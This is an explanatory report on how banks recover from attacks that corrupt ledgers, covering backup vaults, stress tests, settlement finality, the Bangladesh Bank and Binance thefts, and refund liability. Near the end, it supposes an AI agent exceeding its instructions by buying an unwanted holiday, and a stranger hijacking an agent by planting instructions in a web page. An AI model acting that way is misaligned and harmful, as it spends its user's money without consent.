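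Sheltered Harbor is the American banking industry's plan for a bank that has lost both its systems and its ordinary backups. Uptime Institute's *Sheltered Harbor* (2021) links it to the Hamilton Series, a set of simulated crises which showed that duplicate systems and conventional continuity plans gave good protection against infrastructure failures. Sheltered Harbor aims only to restore a bank's core retail services after an attack that those measures cannot handle.

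Every night, a participating bank copies critical customer account data into a standard format and stores the copy in a vault, according to the American Bankers Association's *Sheltered Harbor*. The vault is encrypted, unchangeable and completely separate from the bank's own infrastructure. The bank also chooses a restoration platform in advance. If everything else fails, the platform can read the vault and give customers access to their money while the bank rebuilds its systems. Independent auditors check each participating bank's safeguards before it is certified.

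Participation is voluntary, and regulators support the scheme. Fees are low, but implementation costs vary by bank. Small institutions have reached their first milestone in as little as three months.

If North belonged to Sheltered Harbor, the previous night's copy would show Ana's balance of 10,000 but no later transactions. In the worst case, a bank would lose nearly a full day of payments and have to recover them from other records. Customers would probably accept that if the alternative were no balances at all. The vault also stores whatever the bank puts into it, so if an intruder altered Ana's balance before the nightly copy, the vault would preserve the wrong balance.

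Paper records have some of the same advantages. In *Banks must get serious about measuring and mitigating AI-related risk*, Ludwig recalls the chief executive of a small bank telling him, about a decade earlier, that the bank printed all its records every night in case an attack wiped them. An intruder working from another country can't erase a printout. But re-entering the balances of 50,000 customers at one a minute would take more than 800 hours.

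### What happened when supervisors tested banks

The Bank of England's 2022 test came closest to addressing corrupted payment records. *Thematic findings from the 2022 cyber stress test* (Breeden and Mackinnon, 2023) describes an imaginary attacker who, with an insider's help, changed payee details at two firms at once to redirect payments. The firms discovered the attack outside business hours. The test assumed the attack had succeeded, so it did not examine whether banks could have prevented or detected it. It was also a voluntary desktop exercise with no pass mark. Firms worked out how they would respond but did not have to restore a damaged system.

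British policy at the time was that payments should arrive by the end of the day they were due, even after a severe disruption. The test supported the view that trying to meet this deadline could sometimes destabilise the financial system more than missing it. The Bank's Financial Policy Committee changed its policy to allow for such cases.

The test also showed that banks need a source of clean data before they can restore a service or reroute payments accurately. Breeden and Mackinnon expected payment systems to be key suppliers of that data, and urged banks to prepare reconciliation software before an incident. They also recommended ways to help customers in the meantime, such as emergency cash and larger overdrafts. Such help is sensible because Ana can manage for a few days with an uncertain balance if she can still buy food and pay her rent.

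The European Central Bank (ECB) ran a more practical test in 2024. In its scenario, all preventive measures had failed and an attack had severely affected the databases of each bank's core systems. All 109 participating banks answered a questionnaire and submitted documents, but only 28 had to carry out a real recovery test and prove that it had worked (ECB, 2024). Supervisors visited those 28 in person.

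The ECB concluded that banks had recovery frameworks but needed to improve them. Tuominen (2024), a member of the ECB's supervisory board, wrote in *Enhancing banks' resilience against cyber threats* that banks needed to make sure they could handle worst-case scenarios and meet their own recovery objectives. The ECB's announcement does not give the number of banks that recovered on time or the amount of data they lost. Without those figures, which would be the best available evidence on whether banks can rebuild a ledger, the test supports only cautious optimism.

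Later British tests moved away from corrupted records. The 2024 exercise dealt with wholesale payments, the large transfers between financial institutions. Its three variations were a suspected attack, a confirmed one and a longer one. FIN.'s *BoE sets out thematic findings from 2024 Cyber Stress Test* reports that participants had mature response capabilities but did not fully understand how their decisions could affect financial stability. Regulation Tomorrow's *Thematic findings from the 2024 cyber stress test* (2025) notes that customers may be unable to switch providers during an outage because some wholesale services are too complex and specialised to replace.

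The next test began in April 2026 and concerns the failure of a cloud provider and other outside suppliers. Its findings are due in summer 2027, according to the Bank of England's *Cyber and Operational Resilience Stress Test (CORST)* page. Britain's main public evidence on falsified payment data will therefore still come from a 2022 exercise, held before AI agents could take over even a practice network.

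### Planning for the "day after"

Large American banks have been making their own plans for an AI-related disaster. In October, Mills (2026) reported in *Wall Street prepares for AI's "day after"* that the plans covered how to protect accounts, reassure customers and keep operating after a large-scale attack. The banks were worried mainly about the most advanced AI systems, and less about the agents that customers had given access to their accounts. Several had helped test Anthropic's Mythos early on, partly to learn what such an attack might involve.

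Mills points out that providers of critical infrastructure, including financial firms, must plan for such scenarios, so the plans do not mean that the banks expect a disaster soon. The banks say they have seen no evidence of a hack affecting customers' funds. Mills gives no recovery times or test results, so the plans are not much evidence that recovery would work. The extent of the federal government's planning is also unclear. Reassuring customers is a sensible part of any such plan, since an outage can damage confidence even if every balance is safe.

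### When nobody knows which copy is clean

In the example so far, North knew that the damage began at 10:00. Suppose instead that an intruder starts altering a few balances a day on 1 September and the bank finds out on 1 December. All 91 nightly copies made from 1 September onwards contain false figures. The last clean copy is the one from 31 August, which North may no longer have. If a bank deletes its nightly copies after 30 days, none of the 30 it still has would be clean.

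CPMI-IOSCO calls the last uncorrupted state the "golden point". A bank that has found it can "fix backward", which means restoring that state and replaying everything since. At 10 million payments a day, North would have 910 million to replay. Even if software matched 99.99% of them, staff would have to match the other 91,000, which would take eight people about a year at ten minutes per payment.

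The bank can instead "fix forward", which means it keeps using the current ledger and corrects false entries as it finds them. This avoids a long shutdown, but the bank has to operate with records it does not fully trust. CPMI-IOSCO thinks fixing forward may be viable only when the damage is limited or when rolling back is impractical. Slow corruption can cause extensive damage and also make rolling back impractical, so neither method suits it well.

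North could quickly find the golden point, the last clean copy, if it had a reliable test for corruption. It could check the middle copy, rule out the half that could not contain the golden point, and repeat with the other half. With 365 nightly copies, this would take at most nine checks. North could run them in an isolated recovery environment, a working replica of its systems cut off from the internet and the live network, while other staff dealt with the intruder.

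Testing reliably for damage is hard because a balance of 9,400 looks as plausible as one of 9,500. North can check its balances against the journal, other banks' records and any hash values held outside, which would expose many alterations. But if the intruder forged a payment of 100 from Ana to another North customer at the moment of the theft, the journal would match the balances, the totals would be right and no other bank would have a record to contradict it.

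Write-once storage does not solve this, because it protects false entries as well as true ones. CPMI-IOSCO warns that such storage "does not by itself guarantee recoverability or data integrity". Finding the damage early is more promising. The toolkit suggests copying transactions and positions almost immediately into an environment with no automatic connection to the live system, and frequently comparing the two. If North caught an alteration within a day, it would have to replay one day of payments instead of 91.

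It is hard to say how much AI adds to this danger. An agent could in principle make many small, plausible changes with less labour than a human intruder, but getting them past a bank's reconciliation for three months would be much harder. If an intruder managed it, customers would have some of the best evidence. Ana could show North the statement she downloaded in August and point to the payment of 100 that she never made.

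## Calling back a payment, and the rule that settled payments are final

North Bank can correct its own ledger, but the 6,000 that left Ana's account at 10:00 is now on other banks' ledgers. To get it back, North has to go to court or persuade those banks to return it, and the law deliberately makes this difficult. The claim that an attack can be undone assumes that North will recover both the 1,000 still at South Bank and the 5,000 that the thief moved to a third bank.

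### Why nobody may undo a settled payment

If the law let North cancel the theft at 10:10 and take 6,000 in reserves back from South, South could recover only the 1,000 left in the thief's account. It would lose 5,000, although it had only credited a payment and followed its customer's next instruction. It might then demand the 5,000 from the third bank. If the thief had spent that money on a used car, the third bank would have to take it from the dealer, which would shift Ana's loss to someone just as innocent who had already handed over the car.

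Allowing banks to cancel payments would do harm even when there was no theft. If North could take back any payment, it would be risky for South to let customers spend incoming money until the time for cancelling had passed, and Ana's landlord might wait days to use her rent. Banks can offer payments that arrive in seconds largely because the receiving bank knows it can keep the money.

The stakes are higher when banks settle by netting, adding up what they owe one another and transferring only the difference. Suppose that on one day North owes South 90 million, South owes Harbour Bank 80 million and Harbour owes North 70 million. These payments total 240 million, but after netting North pays 20 million and the other two receive 10 million each. Then suppose North fails that evening and a court cancels its payments to South.

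| Bank | Net result with every payment | Net result without North's payments |
|---|---|---|
| North | Pays 20 million | Receives 70 million |
| South | Receives 10 million | Pays 80 million |
| Harbour | Receives 10 million | Receives 10 million |

South was expecting 10 million and now has to find 80 million. If it can't, Harbour also goes unpaid, and one bank's failure may bring down two more.

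The European Union's *Directive 98/26/EC* (1998) restricts the reversal of payments. Its preamble cites a 1990 report to central bank governors that showed how much risk netting created for the financial system as a whole. Under the directive, payments that entered a system before a participant's insolvency proceedings began remain binding, and no law on setting aside earlier transactions may unwind netting. Nobody inside or outside the system may revoke a payment after the moment set by the system's rules.

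Under Principle 8 of the international CPMI-IOSCO standards, which also set the two-hour recovery target, payment systems should provide clear and certain final settlement by the end of the day a payment is due, and during the day or in real time where necessary. The Reserve Bank of Australia's *Financial Stability Standards for Central Counterparties* (2012) applies the principle to firms that stand between buyers and sellers in financial markets. It defines final settlement as an "irrevocable and unconditional transfer" of an asset, or the discharge of an obligation under the contract.

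Legislators wrote these rules to deal with failing banks, but the rules also help thieves. A payment system that let banks revoke stolen payments would need a way to identify them quickly, and North can't do that reliably even for its own customers.

### What finality leaves open

McKenzie's argument that truly final payments mostly do not exist is easier to reconcile with all this if we separate the transfer between the banks from the claims that people may have afterwards.

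Regulation J, the Federal Reserve's rulebook for its payment services, makes this separation. It covers Fedwire, which banks use mainly for large transfers, and FedNow, which handles instant payments. The eCFR's *Collection of Checks and Other Items by Federal Reserve Banks* (2026) includes the regulation and the Federal Reserve's official commentary. A Fedwire payment reaches the receiving bank when the Federal Reserve credits that bank's account or sends it the payment order, whichever happens first. According to the commentary, the credit is "final and irrevocable when made", but the Federal Reserve keeps its right to recover money under the law of mistake and restitution. Finality also does not affect legal process or other people's claims on the funds, so a court could still freeze the thief's account.

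The European Union took the same approach. A victim of fraud may sue to recover the money, as long as this does not unwind the netting or revoke the payment within the system. If Ana won, the thief would have to make a new payment to her, and the 10:00 payment would remain final.

McKenzie is therefore right that a final payment need not be the end of the matter. For the victim, though, the remaining claim is worth only as much as her chance of finding the thief with money in his account. (North may have to refund Ana even if it recovers nothing, which is a separate question.)

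### Cancelling a payment under American law

In the United States, the rules for cancelling a wire come from article 4A of the Uniform Commercial Code, a model law that the states have adopted. The New York State Senate's *Cancellation and Amendment of Payment Order* (2025) gives New York's version. A sender can cancel an order if the cancellation reaches the receiving bank in time for the bank to act on it before accepting the order. If the sender and the bank have agreed on a security procedure, the cancellation must also pass that procedure unless the bank agrees otherwise. The security check prevents a thief from cancelling other people's genuine payments.

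Once a bank has accepted the order, cancellation needs that bank's agreement, unless the payment system's rules allow it without. A bank in the middle of the chain must also get the order it sent to the next bank cancelled. When the request reaches the payee's bank, even a willing bank can agree only if the payment carried out an unauthorised order or resulted from one of three mistakes by a sender:

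- the sender had already made the same payment;
- the payee was not entitled to receive money from the payer;
- the amount was more than the payee was entitled to.

No payment system's rules can override these limits. Ana's case falls within them because she never authorised the 6,000, so South may agree to cancel the payment, but it doesn't have to and has little reason to. If it cancels, it may recover from the thief whatever the law of mistake and restitution allows, which in practice is the 1,000. Unless the sender and the receiving bank have agreed otherwise, the sender must cover the losses and legal costs that the bank incurs because of a cancellation, even if the attempt fails. If South returned the full 6,000 and claimed its 5,000 loss under this rule, the sending side would end up bearing that loss.

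The outcome would be less clear if a caller had talked Ana into sending the money. She would have authorised the payment, so her bank would have to argue that she had made a mistake and that the payee was not entitled to the money. LexisNexis' *Cancellation And Amendment Of Payment Orders* (2019) discusses a Pennsylvania case in which a hacker tricked a law firm into wiring $580,000 for a client who did not exist. The court based its decision partly on these cancellation rules, which the article calls "quite bank-friendly".

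### How the main types of payment compare

Ana's chances would also depend on how the money moved. The table describes American practice and splits ACH payments, which are processed in batches, into debits (pulled by the payee) and credits (pushed by the payer).

| Payment type | When it becomes final | Who can ask for the money back | On what grounds | Must the receiving bank agree? |
|---|---|---|---|---|
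| Card | Often only after months, when the time for disputes runs out | The cardholder, through her bank | Fraud, undelivered goods, billing errors | No, though the merchant can contest the claim |
| ACH debit | Settles within a day or two, but a consumer's bank can return an unauthorised debit for about 60 days | The account holder, through her bank | She did not authorise it | No |
| ACH credit | Settles the same day or within a day or two | The sender or its bank | Certain errors, or suspected fraud | For fraud, yes |
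| Wire (Fedwire) | When the Federal Reserve credits the receiving bank or sends it the order | The sender's bank | An unauthorised order or one of the three mistakes | Yes |
| Instant payment (FedNow) | Within seconds | The sender's bank | Error or fraud | Yes, and it may return only part |

Card payments are the easiest to reverse because the card networks' rules bind the merchant's bank in advance. The merchant has also agreed to those rules and usually wants to keep taking cards, so there is someone to collect from, whereas a thief who receives a wire has no such reason to stay reachable.

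The 60-day right to return ACH debits is also of limited use against account takeovers. Sanction Scanner's *FedNow and Instant Payment Fraud* contrasts that right with FedNow payments, which it says cannot be recalled. But the thief pushed the money out of Ana's account, so an ACH payment would have been a credit, which the 60-day right does not cover. North would have had to ask South to return it.

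The Federal Reserve Banks' *FedNow Service Operating Procedures* (2026) let a bank send a return request, a standard message asking for some or all of a payment back. Banks should normally send it within 60 days, but that limit does not apply to reports of fraud. The receiving bank decides whether to return the money. If it agrees, it sends the money as a new payment, which takes seconds. Sanction Scanner, which sells screening software to banks, therefore goes slightly too far about FedNow, but it is right that recovery depends on the receiving bank's cooperation and on how quickly somebody notices the fraud.

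### What the recall finds at South Bank

Suppose Ana sees an alert at 10:04 and phones North, which sends South a return request at 10:07. South freezes the thief's account at once and agrees to return the money left in it. North gets 1,000 of the 6,000, or about 17%. If the request had arrived before 10:05, all 6,000 would still have been in the account.

The other 5,000 is harder to recover. The 10:00 payment was unauthorised because Ana had not consented to it. But the thief ordered the 10:05 payment from his own account, so it was neither unauthorised nor a mistake, and the article 4A grounds for cancellation don't seem to cover it. South can tell the third bank that the money is stolen and ask for help, but the third bank may want a court order before it takes money from its customer. If the thief has moved the money again by then, somebody has to start over with a fourth bank.

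Faster payments make this problem much worse. Suppose North had sent the 6,000 in an ACH batch at 10:00 and it had reached South at 8:30 the next morning. Ana and North would have had 22½ hours to report the theft before the thief could move the money. With an instant payment, they have only until the thief moves it. A thief working by hand might take five minutes, as Ana's did. A program that moved the money as soon as it arrived might take five seconds, and it could do the same for thousands of thefts at once. A simple script could do this, but unlike a script, an AI agent could adapt when a bank blocked a transfer.

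Banks answer requests much more slowly than this. The Federal Reserve Banks strongly recommend that the receiving bank reply by midnight on the next business day. If the theft happened at 6 p.m. on a Friday, South could reply as late as the end of Monday, 78 hours later, and still meet the guideline. If South told North that it needed to investigate, it could take up to ten business days to give a final answer. These periods are reasonable for a mistaken payment, where the payee can probably still be found, but far too long for a theft.

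The receiving bank can do more if it acts before crediting the money. Under Regulation J, a bank that accepts a FedNow payment must normally pay its customer immediately, but it can ask for more time if it has reasonable cause to believe that the customer isn't entitled to the money. FedNow calls this status "accept without posting". The payment settles between the banks, but the payee cannot spend it. If South had done this at 10:00, the whole 6,000 would still have been in the account when North's request arrived, but South's software would have had to detect something suspicious within seconds.

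### The Bangladesh Bank theft

Thieves tested almost all of this in February 2016, when they tried to rob Bangladesh's central bank, Bangladesh Bank, which kept dollar reserves in an account at the Federal Reserve Bank of New York. On Thursday 4 February, hackers who had broken into Bangladesh Bank's network used its SWIFT connection to send 35 payment orders in its name. The orders totaled about $951 million, according to an American indictment of three North Koreans described in Radio Free Asia's *US Charges Three North Korean Spies for Attempted Cybertheft of $1.3B Worldwide*.

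The orders arrived through the proper channel with valid credentials, so authentication did not stop them. The New York Fed paid five of them, totaling $101 million. According to The Daily Star's *How millions from the Bangladesh Bank heist disappeared*, the Fed sent $20 million to Sri Lanka and, within a few minutes, $81 million to accounts at Rizal Commercial Banking Corporation (RCBC) in the Philippines.

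Most of the remaining transfers were stopped by luck. The RCBC branch was on Jupiter Street, and Jupiter was also the name of a shipping company under American sanctions. A check meant to catch sanctions violations, not fraud, flagged the match. The New York Fed's staff then looked more closely and did not pay the other 30 orders, worth about $850 million.

The thieves misspelled the payee of the $20 million, a supposed foundation, as "fundation". Deutsche Bank, which was passing the payment along, and the receiving bank in Sri Lanka both queried it with Bangladesh Bank, which cancelled it and got the money back because of the error. *Bangladesh Bank honours Sri Lankan bankers for foiling 2016 cyber heist* (Ada Derana, 2025) reports that Bangladesh Bank held a ceremony in July 2025 to honour officials of the Sri Lankan bank. They deserved it, because many banks would have missed the error.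 In the United States, a payee's bank may generally go by the account number and ignore the name, as long as it does not know that the two conflict. Banks should not count on such errors in future, since a thief using a language model would be unlikely to misspell "foundation".

The $81 million theft from Bangladesh Bank shows how a recall can fail. The thieves had interfered with the payment confirmations that would normally have alerted the bank's staff. The New York Fed sent two messages about "doubtful" instructions on the Thursday, but few people were at work in Bangladesh over the Friday and Saturday weekend. Financial Advisor reports that the bank did not discover the fraud until two days later, partly because of a printer error. Its staff then emailed and faxed a stop order to New York. They also tried to phone on Saturday and Sunday, but it was the weekend in New York and, according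 to Financial Advisor, nobody was available. Monday was a public holiday in the Philippines for the Lunar New Year.

RCBC then allowed the money to leave. Bangladeshi investigators accuse its staff of ignoring the request to halt transactions, according to The New Nation, a newspaper in Dhaka. Much of the money went into casinos. RCBC returned only $68,000 that month, less than 0.1% of what it had received.

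Philippine authorities recovered more by pursuing the people who had ended up with the money. Reuters' *Bangladesh retrieves a fifth of $81 million stolen in cyber heist* reports that they handed over $15.25 million later that year. The Daily Observer reports that this money came from a casino owner and that $66.4 million is still missing.

| Stage | Amount |
|---|---|
| Thieves ordered | about $951 million |
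| New York Fed did not pay | about $850 million |
| New York Fed sent | $101 million |
| Sri Lankan bank returned | $20 million |
| RCBC received | $81 million |
| Bangladesh later recovered | about $15 million |
| Still missing | about $66 million |

The thieves kept only about 7% of the money they had requested, almost entirely because payments were stopped before the payee could spend them. Bangladesh recovered less than a fifth of the money that reached accounts the thieves controlled.

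A bank can still sue after a payment is final, but Bangladesh Bank's legal claims have moved slowly. It sued in a federal court in New York in 2019, and its case against RCBC there failed. A case in the state courts was still active in 2026, when RCBC asked the New York Supreme Court to seal some of the documents. In September 2025, a court in Dhaka ordered the confiscation of the full $81 million from RCBC, according to BSS's *Dhaka Court orders confiscation of $81m from RCBC in BB reserve heist* (2025). Bangladeshi police admitted that they did not know how soon they could collect it. Their own investigation was also unfinished on 25 November 2026, when the news site bdnews24 reported that the deadline for the investigators' report had been postponed for the hundredth time.

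### Money with no bank to call

Bangladesh Bank could at least ask other banks to stop or return the stolen money. A cryptocurrency such as bitcoin runs on a blockchain, a shared ledger that thousands of computers keep and update by common rules. Nobody owns the ledger, and a payment needs only the correct digital key. If a thief gets the key and makes a payment, no institution can order it reversed.

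People have reversed such a theft on a large scale once, by changing the rules. In 2016, investors put about $150 million worth of ether, the currency of the Ethereum blockchain, into The DAO, an investment fund run by smart contracts. That June, an attacker exploited a flaw in its code and moved about 3.6 million ether, then worth more than $50 million, into a separate contract. The DAO's rules prevented the attacker from withdrawing the ether for several weeks. In that time, Ethereum's developers wrote new software that moved The DAO's ether, including what the attacker had taken, to a contract from which investors could reclaim it. Most of the network adopted the software in July.

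The change moved only The DAO's ether and left everybody else's payments since June in place. Newspapers often call it a rollback, although the ledger did not return to an earlier state. A minority rejected the change on principle and kept running the old software. Their version of the ledger, in which the attacker kept the ether, still exists as a separate currency called Ethereum Classic. The reversal succeeded largely because the stolen ether could not move in the meantime. If the attacker had been able to sell it at once, taking it back would have meant taking it from whoever bought it, as with the car dealer.

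The victims of the theft from Binance, the large cryptocurrency exchange, had no such pause. On 29 October 2026, hackers emptied its internet-connected wallets on ten blockchains and took about $6.3 billion, most of it in about 20 minutes, according to Novaknown's *Binance's $6.36bn Hack* (2026). The FBI blamed TraderTraitor, a North Korean hacking group. To undo the theft as Ethereum's users undid the DAO theft, the users of several blockchains would have had to agree separately to reverse it, while the coins were already moving.

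Some of the stolen money could be frozen because it was in tokens issued by Tether and Circle. Each token is meant to be worth a dollar, and the companies can block any wallet that holds their tokens. Tether froze about $971 million 37 minutes after the main theft, and Circle froze $823 million three minutes later. Together they froze 28% of the total. The thieves also held about $2.4 billion in ether and bitcoin, which no issuer can freeze.

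*Feds announce seizure of $1.2 billion from Binance theft* (Greig, 2026) reports that by 12 November cryptocurrency platforms had frozen $2.7 billion, and the US Justice Department had court permission to seize or restrain more than $1.2 billion of that. An official at the department said it had halted "about half" of the theft, but $2.7 billion is closer to 43%. On 23 November, prosecutors began proceedings to seize more than $1 billion in Circle's tokens, according to *US moves to recover over $1B in crypto* (Casiano, 2026). Freezing the money stops the thieves from spending it but does not return it to the victims.

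This compares surprisingly well with the theft from Bangladesh Bank, where about 35% of the money that left New York eventually came back. Circle could act quickly because everyone who holds its tokens, wherever they are, has a claim on Circle, much like customers of a single bank. North can block only accounts on its own ledger and has to ask other banks for help. So dollar tokens are easier to freeze than ordinary dollars that have passed through several banks, and bitcoin is much harder.

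AI played some part in the Binance theft, though it is hard to say how large. According to Binance's account, summarised in EconoTimes' *Binance Traces $6.34 Billion Theft to Months-Long Intrusion Campaign* (2026), the attackers tampered with a download for developers, ran a fake recruitment process and used Binance's internal AI tools to reach the devices of engineers who worked on its wallets. The rest of the theft did not obviously need AI, since hackers were using fake job offers and tampered software long before AI agents, and an ordinary script can empty wallets in 20 minutes.

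Automation may have mattered more after the theft. Greig reports that several security firms said North Korea and others were using new automated methods to launder the coins, and that the Justice Department said the laundering was continuing. When software does more of this work, people have less time to trace and freeze a coin before it moves again.

Binance had meanwhile covered most of its customers' potential losses. By 31 October, two days after the theft, it said it had replaced 98% of the affected token assets, although the thieves had returned nothing.

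## Who bears a loss that cannot be reversed

Binance could fully repay most of its customers while the thieves still held the money because it covered the loss itself. A bank refund works the same way. If South Bank returns the 1,000 left in the thief's account and nobody ever recovers the other 5,000, the law can only determine who bears that loss.

| What happens | Ana loses | North loses | South loses | Total |
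|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nobody refunds Ana | 5,000 | 0 | 0 | 5,000 |
| North refunds her | 0 | 5,000 | 0 | 5,000 |
| North and South share the refund | 0 | 2,500 | 2,500 | 5,000 |

A refund matters a great deal to Ana, but it does not change the total loss. Her chance of getting one depends mainly on where she lives, whether the account is personal, and whether the law treats the payment as authorised.

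### American consumers

Regulation E, which implements the Electronic Fund Transfer Act of 1978, covers most electronic payments from American consumers' accounts, though generally not wires. BankersOnline's *Part 1005* defines a transfer as unauthorised if someone other than the consumer initiates it "without actual authority" and she gets no benefit from it. The definition excludes transfers by anyone she gave her card or password to, and transfers that she or an accomplice makes with fraudulent intent. It also excludes transfers by the bank's employees, but she isn't liable for those.

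If Ana tells North within two business days of learning that someone has stolen her password, she loses at most $50. If she takes longer, she can lose up to $500. She also has 60 days after North sends a statement to report any theft that appears on it. If she misses that deadline, her liability is unlimited for later thefts that a timely report would have prevented. Carelessness does not raise these limits, even if she wrote her password on a note stuck to her laptop.

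North normally has ten business days to investigate. It can take up to 45 days, or 90 for some payments, if it provisionally credits Ana's account within those ten days. She can spend that money, but North can take it back if it concludes that she authorised the payment. The burden of proof is on the bank, as the Consumer Bankers Association's *Agentic AI Payments* (2026) explains.

Whether a customer deceived by an imitated voice has this protection depends on who sends the money. If the caller talks Ana into reading out her login details and then makes the transfer himself, the transfer is unauthorised. The *Electronic Fund Transfers FAQs* from the CFPB, the federal consumer finance regulator, treat credentials obtained by "fraudulent inducement" like credentials stolen in a data breach. If he talks her into sending the money herself, she initiated the transfer, and Regulation E gives her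 no right to a refund.

These rights also depend on enforcement. Adam Rust's *Statement for the Record* (2026), written for the Consumer Federation of America, cites two cases from the winter of 2024–25. The CFPB sued the company behind the Zelle payment network and three large banks over an estimated $870 million in consumer losses. It also ordered Block, which owns Cash App, to pay $175 million, partly for failing to investigate unauthorised payments properly. The CFPB dropped the Zelle case in March 2025.

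### American businesses

A company whose account is robbed by wire has much weaker protection. Under article 4A, the model law that also governs cancellations, a bank must in principle refund a payment its customer did not authorise. But the customer bears the loss if all of the following are true:

- the customer and the bank had agreed on a security procedure for checking payment orders;
- the procedure was a "commercially reasonable" way of preventing unauthorised orders;
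- the bank followed the procedure, and any written instructions from the customer, and accepted the order in good faith.

A judge decides whether the procedure was reasonable, considering the customer's wishes, the usual size and frequency of its payments, the alternatives the bank offered and what similar banks do. Even if the procedure was reasonable, the customer can avoid the loss by proving that the thief did not get in through the customer's staff, systems or information. This is hard to prove, because a company rarely knows how a thief got its password.

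Two court cases show how the test of commercial reasonableness works. In 2009, thieves with stolen credentials sent about $589,000 from the account of Patco, a construction company in Maine, and the bank recovered or blocked about $243,000 of it. The bank's software had scored the payments as unusually risky, but nobody acted on the scores. A federal appeals court ruled in 2012 that the bank's security procedure was not commercially reasonable. In 2014, another appeals court made Choice Escrow, a Missouri company, bear the loss of a $440,000 wire. Choice had declined its bank's offer of a system that required two employees to approve each payment.

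The test sensibly gives both sides a reason to take precautions. But "commercially reasonable" depends partly on what other banks do, and common practice may lag behind attackers' methods. A password and a security question might have seemed reasonable in 2005 but would be hard to defend now.

If an imitated voice persuades an employee with payment authority to send money, as happened at Arup, the payment is authorised and the test doesn't help the company.

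### The European Union

The Payment Services Directive of 2015 requires European banks to refund an unauthorised payment by the end of the next business day after they learn of it. The customer may have to bear up to €50 of the loss, or all of it if she acted fraudulently or with gross negligence.

Some banks used the last exception to refuse refunds. A customer of a Polish bank was selling something online when a supposed buyer sent her a link to a copy of the bank's website. She entered her login details there, and the scammer took about €700. The bank said she had been grossly negligent and refused to pay. Banks may resist refunds because they see the rules as unfair. Silvija Krupena of RedCompass Labs objected that Britain's rules make banks absorb the cost of scams that nobody stops at the source (Payment Expert, 2026).

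The EU's highest court nevertheless ruled against the Polish bank's approach on 15 October 2026. According to the Court of Justice's *Payment services* (2026), a bank must refund an unauthorised payment immediately, even if it thinks the customer was grossly negligent. It can then try to reclaim the money, but it has to prove the negligence. The bank can withhold the immediate refund only if it has reasonable grounds to suspect the customer of fraud and reports those grounds to the national authority. Ana would therefore have her money during the dispute, and North would have to decide whether it was worth pursuing her.

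The directive does not make banks refund customers who were tricked into paying. Payment firms resident in Ireland recorded €112.7 million in fraud losses in 2025, and customers bore €84 million of that, about three-quarters, according to EconoTimes' *Irish Central Bank Calls for Payment Safeguards as Fraud Losses Rise* (2026).

A new Payment Services Regulation would close part of this gap by requiring banks, subject to conditions, to refund customers deceived by fraudsters posing as the bank within 15 business days. This would help Ana if the caller had imitated someone from North's fraud team, but not if the caller had imitated her sister. EU governments adopted their position on the regulation on 29 October by 27 votes to 0 (Berryman, *Two EU sites, two clocks*, 2026). A committee of the European Parliament approved the rules on 1 December, and The Portugal Brief's *Victims of Fake Bank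 Calls Would Get Their Money Back* (2026) reports that the final vote is due on 14 December.

Il Sole 24 Ore Radiocor's *Ue* reports that the rules will start to apply between 18 and 21 months after publication. If the EU published them in January 2027, the earliest would apply in July 2028.

### Britain's refunds for deceived customers

Britain kept the European rules on unauthorised payments after leaving the EU, and since October 2024 it has also required refunds for authorised push payment fraud. The sending bank refunds the customer, and the receiving bank reimburses it for half. If a caller had tricked Ana into sending the 6,000, North and South would share the 5,000 loss, apart from any excess she had to pay. The third bank, where the 5,000 went, would pay nothing, because the rule covers only the victim's bank and the bank that received her payment.

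The scheme covers individuals, very small businesses and charities that pay by Faster Payments (Britain's instant payment system) or CHAPS (its system for large payments). Banks must refund up to £85,000 per claim. They may deduct an excess of up to £100, but not if the customer is vulnerable. Which?'s *How scam refund rules are reducing fraud* notes that the regulator had planned a limit of £415,000 but lowered it after objections from parts of the industry. The lower limit covers more than 99% of eligible claims, according to Frontier Economics' *Independent Evaluation of APP Scam Policies* (2026), which the regulator commissioned.

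More importantly, the scheme excludes card payments, international transfers, payments to cryptocurrency exchanges, most transfers between a customer's own accounts, and disputes over the quality of goods. A bank can also refuse a claim from a customer who was complicit or grossly careless, or who waited more than 13 months to report the fraud.

In the first 18 months, banks refunded £316 million, or 88% of the money lost in eligible claims, according to the Payment Systems Regulator (2026). They closed 82% of claims within five business days. But only 301,500 of the roughly 438,300 claims customers made were in scope. Using a broader measure that included many ineligible scams, Frontier Economics found that the share refunded rose from 54% to 65%. Results for individual firms ranged from 21% to 94%, partly because they recorded scams differently.

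In a survey by the Payment Systems Regulator (2025), more than a third of victims said they had received no money back, and around half of those had not tried to recover it.

### When the customer's own agent makes the payment

Suppose Ana gives an AI agent her banking password to pay her bills, and it spends $2,000 on a holiday she didn't want. In the United States, Regulation E's exclusion for people to whom she gave her password may apply. The exclusion was written with relatives and colleagues in mind. For example, if Ana lends her brother her card to withdraw $50 and he withdraws $500, she is liable for all of it unless she had already told the bank that he no longer had permission.

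Lawyers disagree about whether the same applies to software. The law firm Goodwin's *Authorizing Agentic Payments* (2026) calls the matter "largely settled" and says that a customer who has shared her login details with a person or an AI generally has to accept the resulting payments, unless she has told the bank that she has withdrawn permission or the bank has breached its own security procedures. Lande's *New Reg E Liability* (2026) warns that the spread of AI tools could "dramatically increase bank liability". The Consumer Bankers Association says that the consumer may be liable, but treats the question as open.

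Ana's best textual argument is that the exclusion covers a "person" to whom she gave the password, and Regulation E defines a person as a human being or an organisation, which an AI agent is not. But this argument can also weaken her claim, because a transfer is unauthorised only if a "person other than the consumer" initiates it. If the agent is not a person, a court could decide that Ana made the payment herself using a tool. If the court instead decided that the company running the agent initiated the payment, the exclusion would apply, because the company is a person and she gave it her password. Goodwin's reading therefore seems stronger when an agent simply exceeds its instructions.

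North's argument is weaker when a stranger hijacks the agent, for example by planting false instructions in a web page it reads. The stranger is a person, has no authority, and never received anything from Ana. She could argue that he initiated the payment and used the agent much as a thief uses a stolen card. North could answer that the payment came from the agent she had let in, and that North had no way to see the hijacking. Ana's case would be stronger still if the stranger got the password out of the agent and logged in himself, since that looks like an ordinary stolen login.

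No American regulator has resolved this. Chargeflow (2026), which sells software for handling payment disputes, found no CFPB rule or guidance on AI agents as of November 2026. It reports that on 25 September Andrew Ferguson, chairman of the Federal Trade Commission (FTC), said this was not the time for new laws on AI agents. He also warned companies against using agents to avoid blame, and said audit trails show what really happened. These were only remarks, and the FTC does not supervise banks. An audit trail would also be of limited help here, because North's would show only that Ana's password was used.

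Under European and British law, the first question is whether the customer consented in the way she had agreed with her bank. Ana could argue that she never consented to the holiday, and North could argue that she consented to whatever the agent did with her password. If a court agreed with Ana, North would have to refund her, though it might try to avoid this by showing that sharing the password was gross negligence. Britain's scheme for deceived customers is poorly suited to a hijacking, because the stranger deceived the agent and not Ana.

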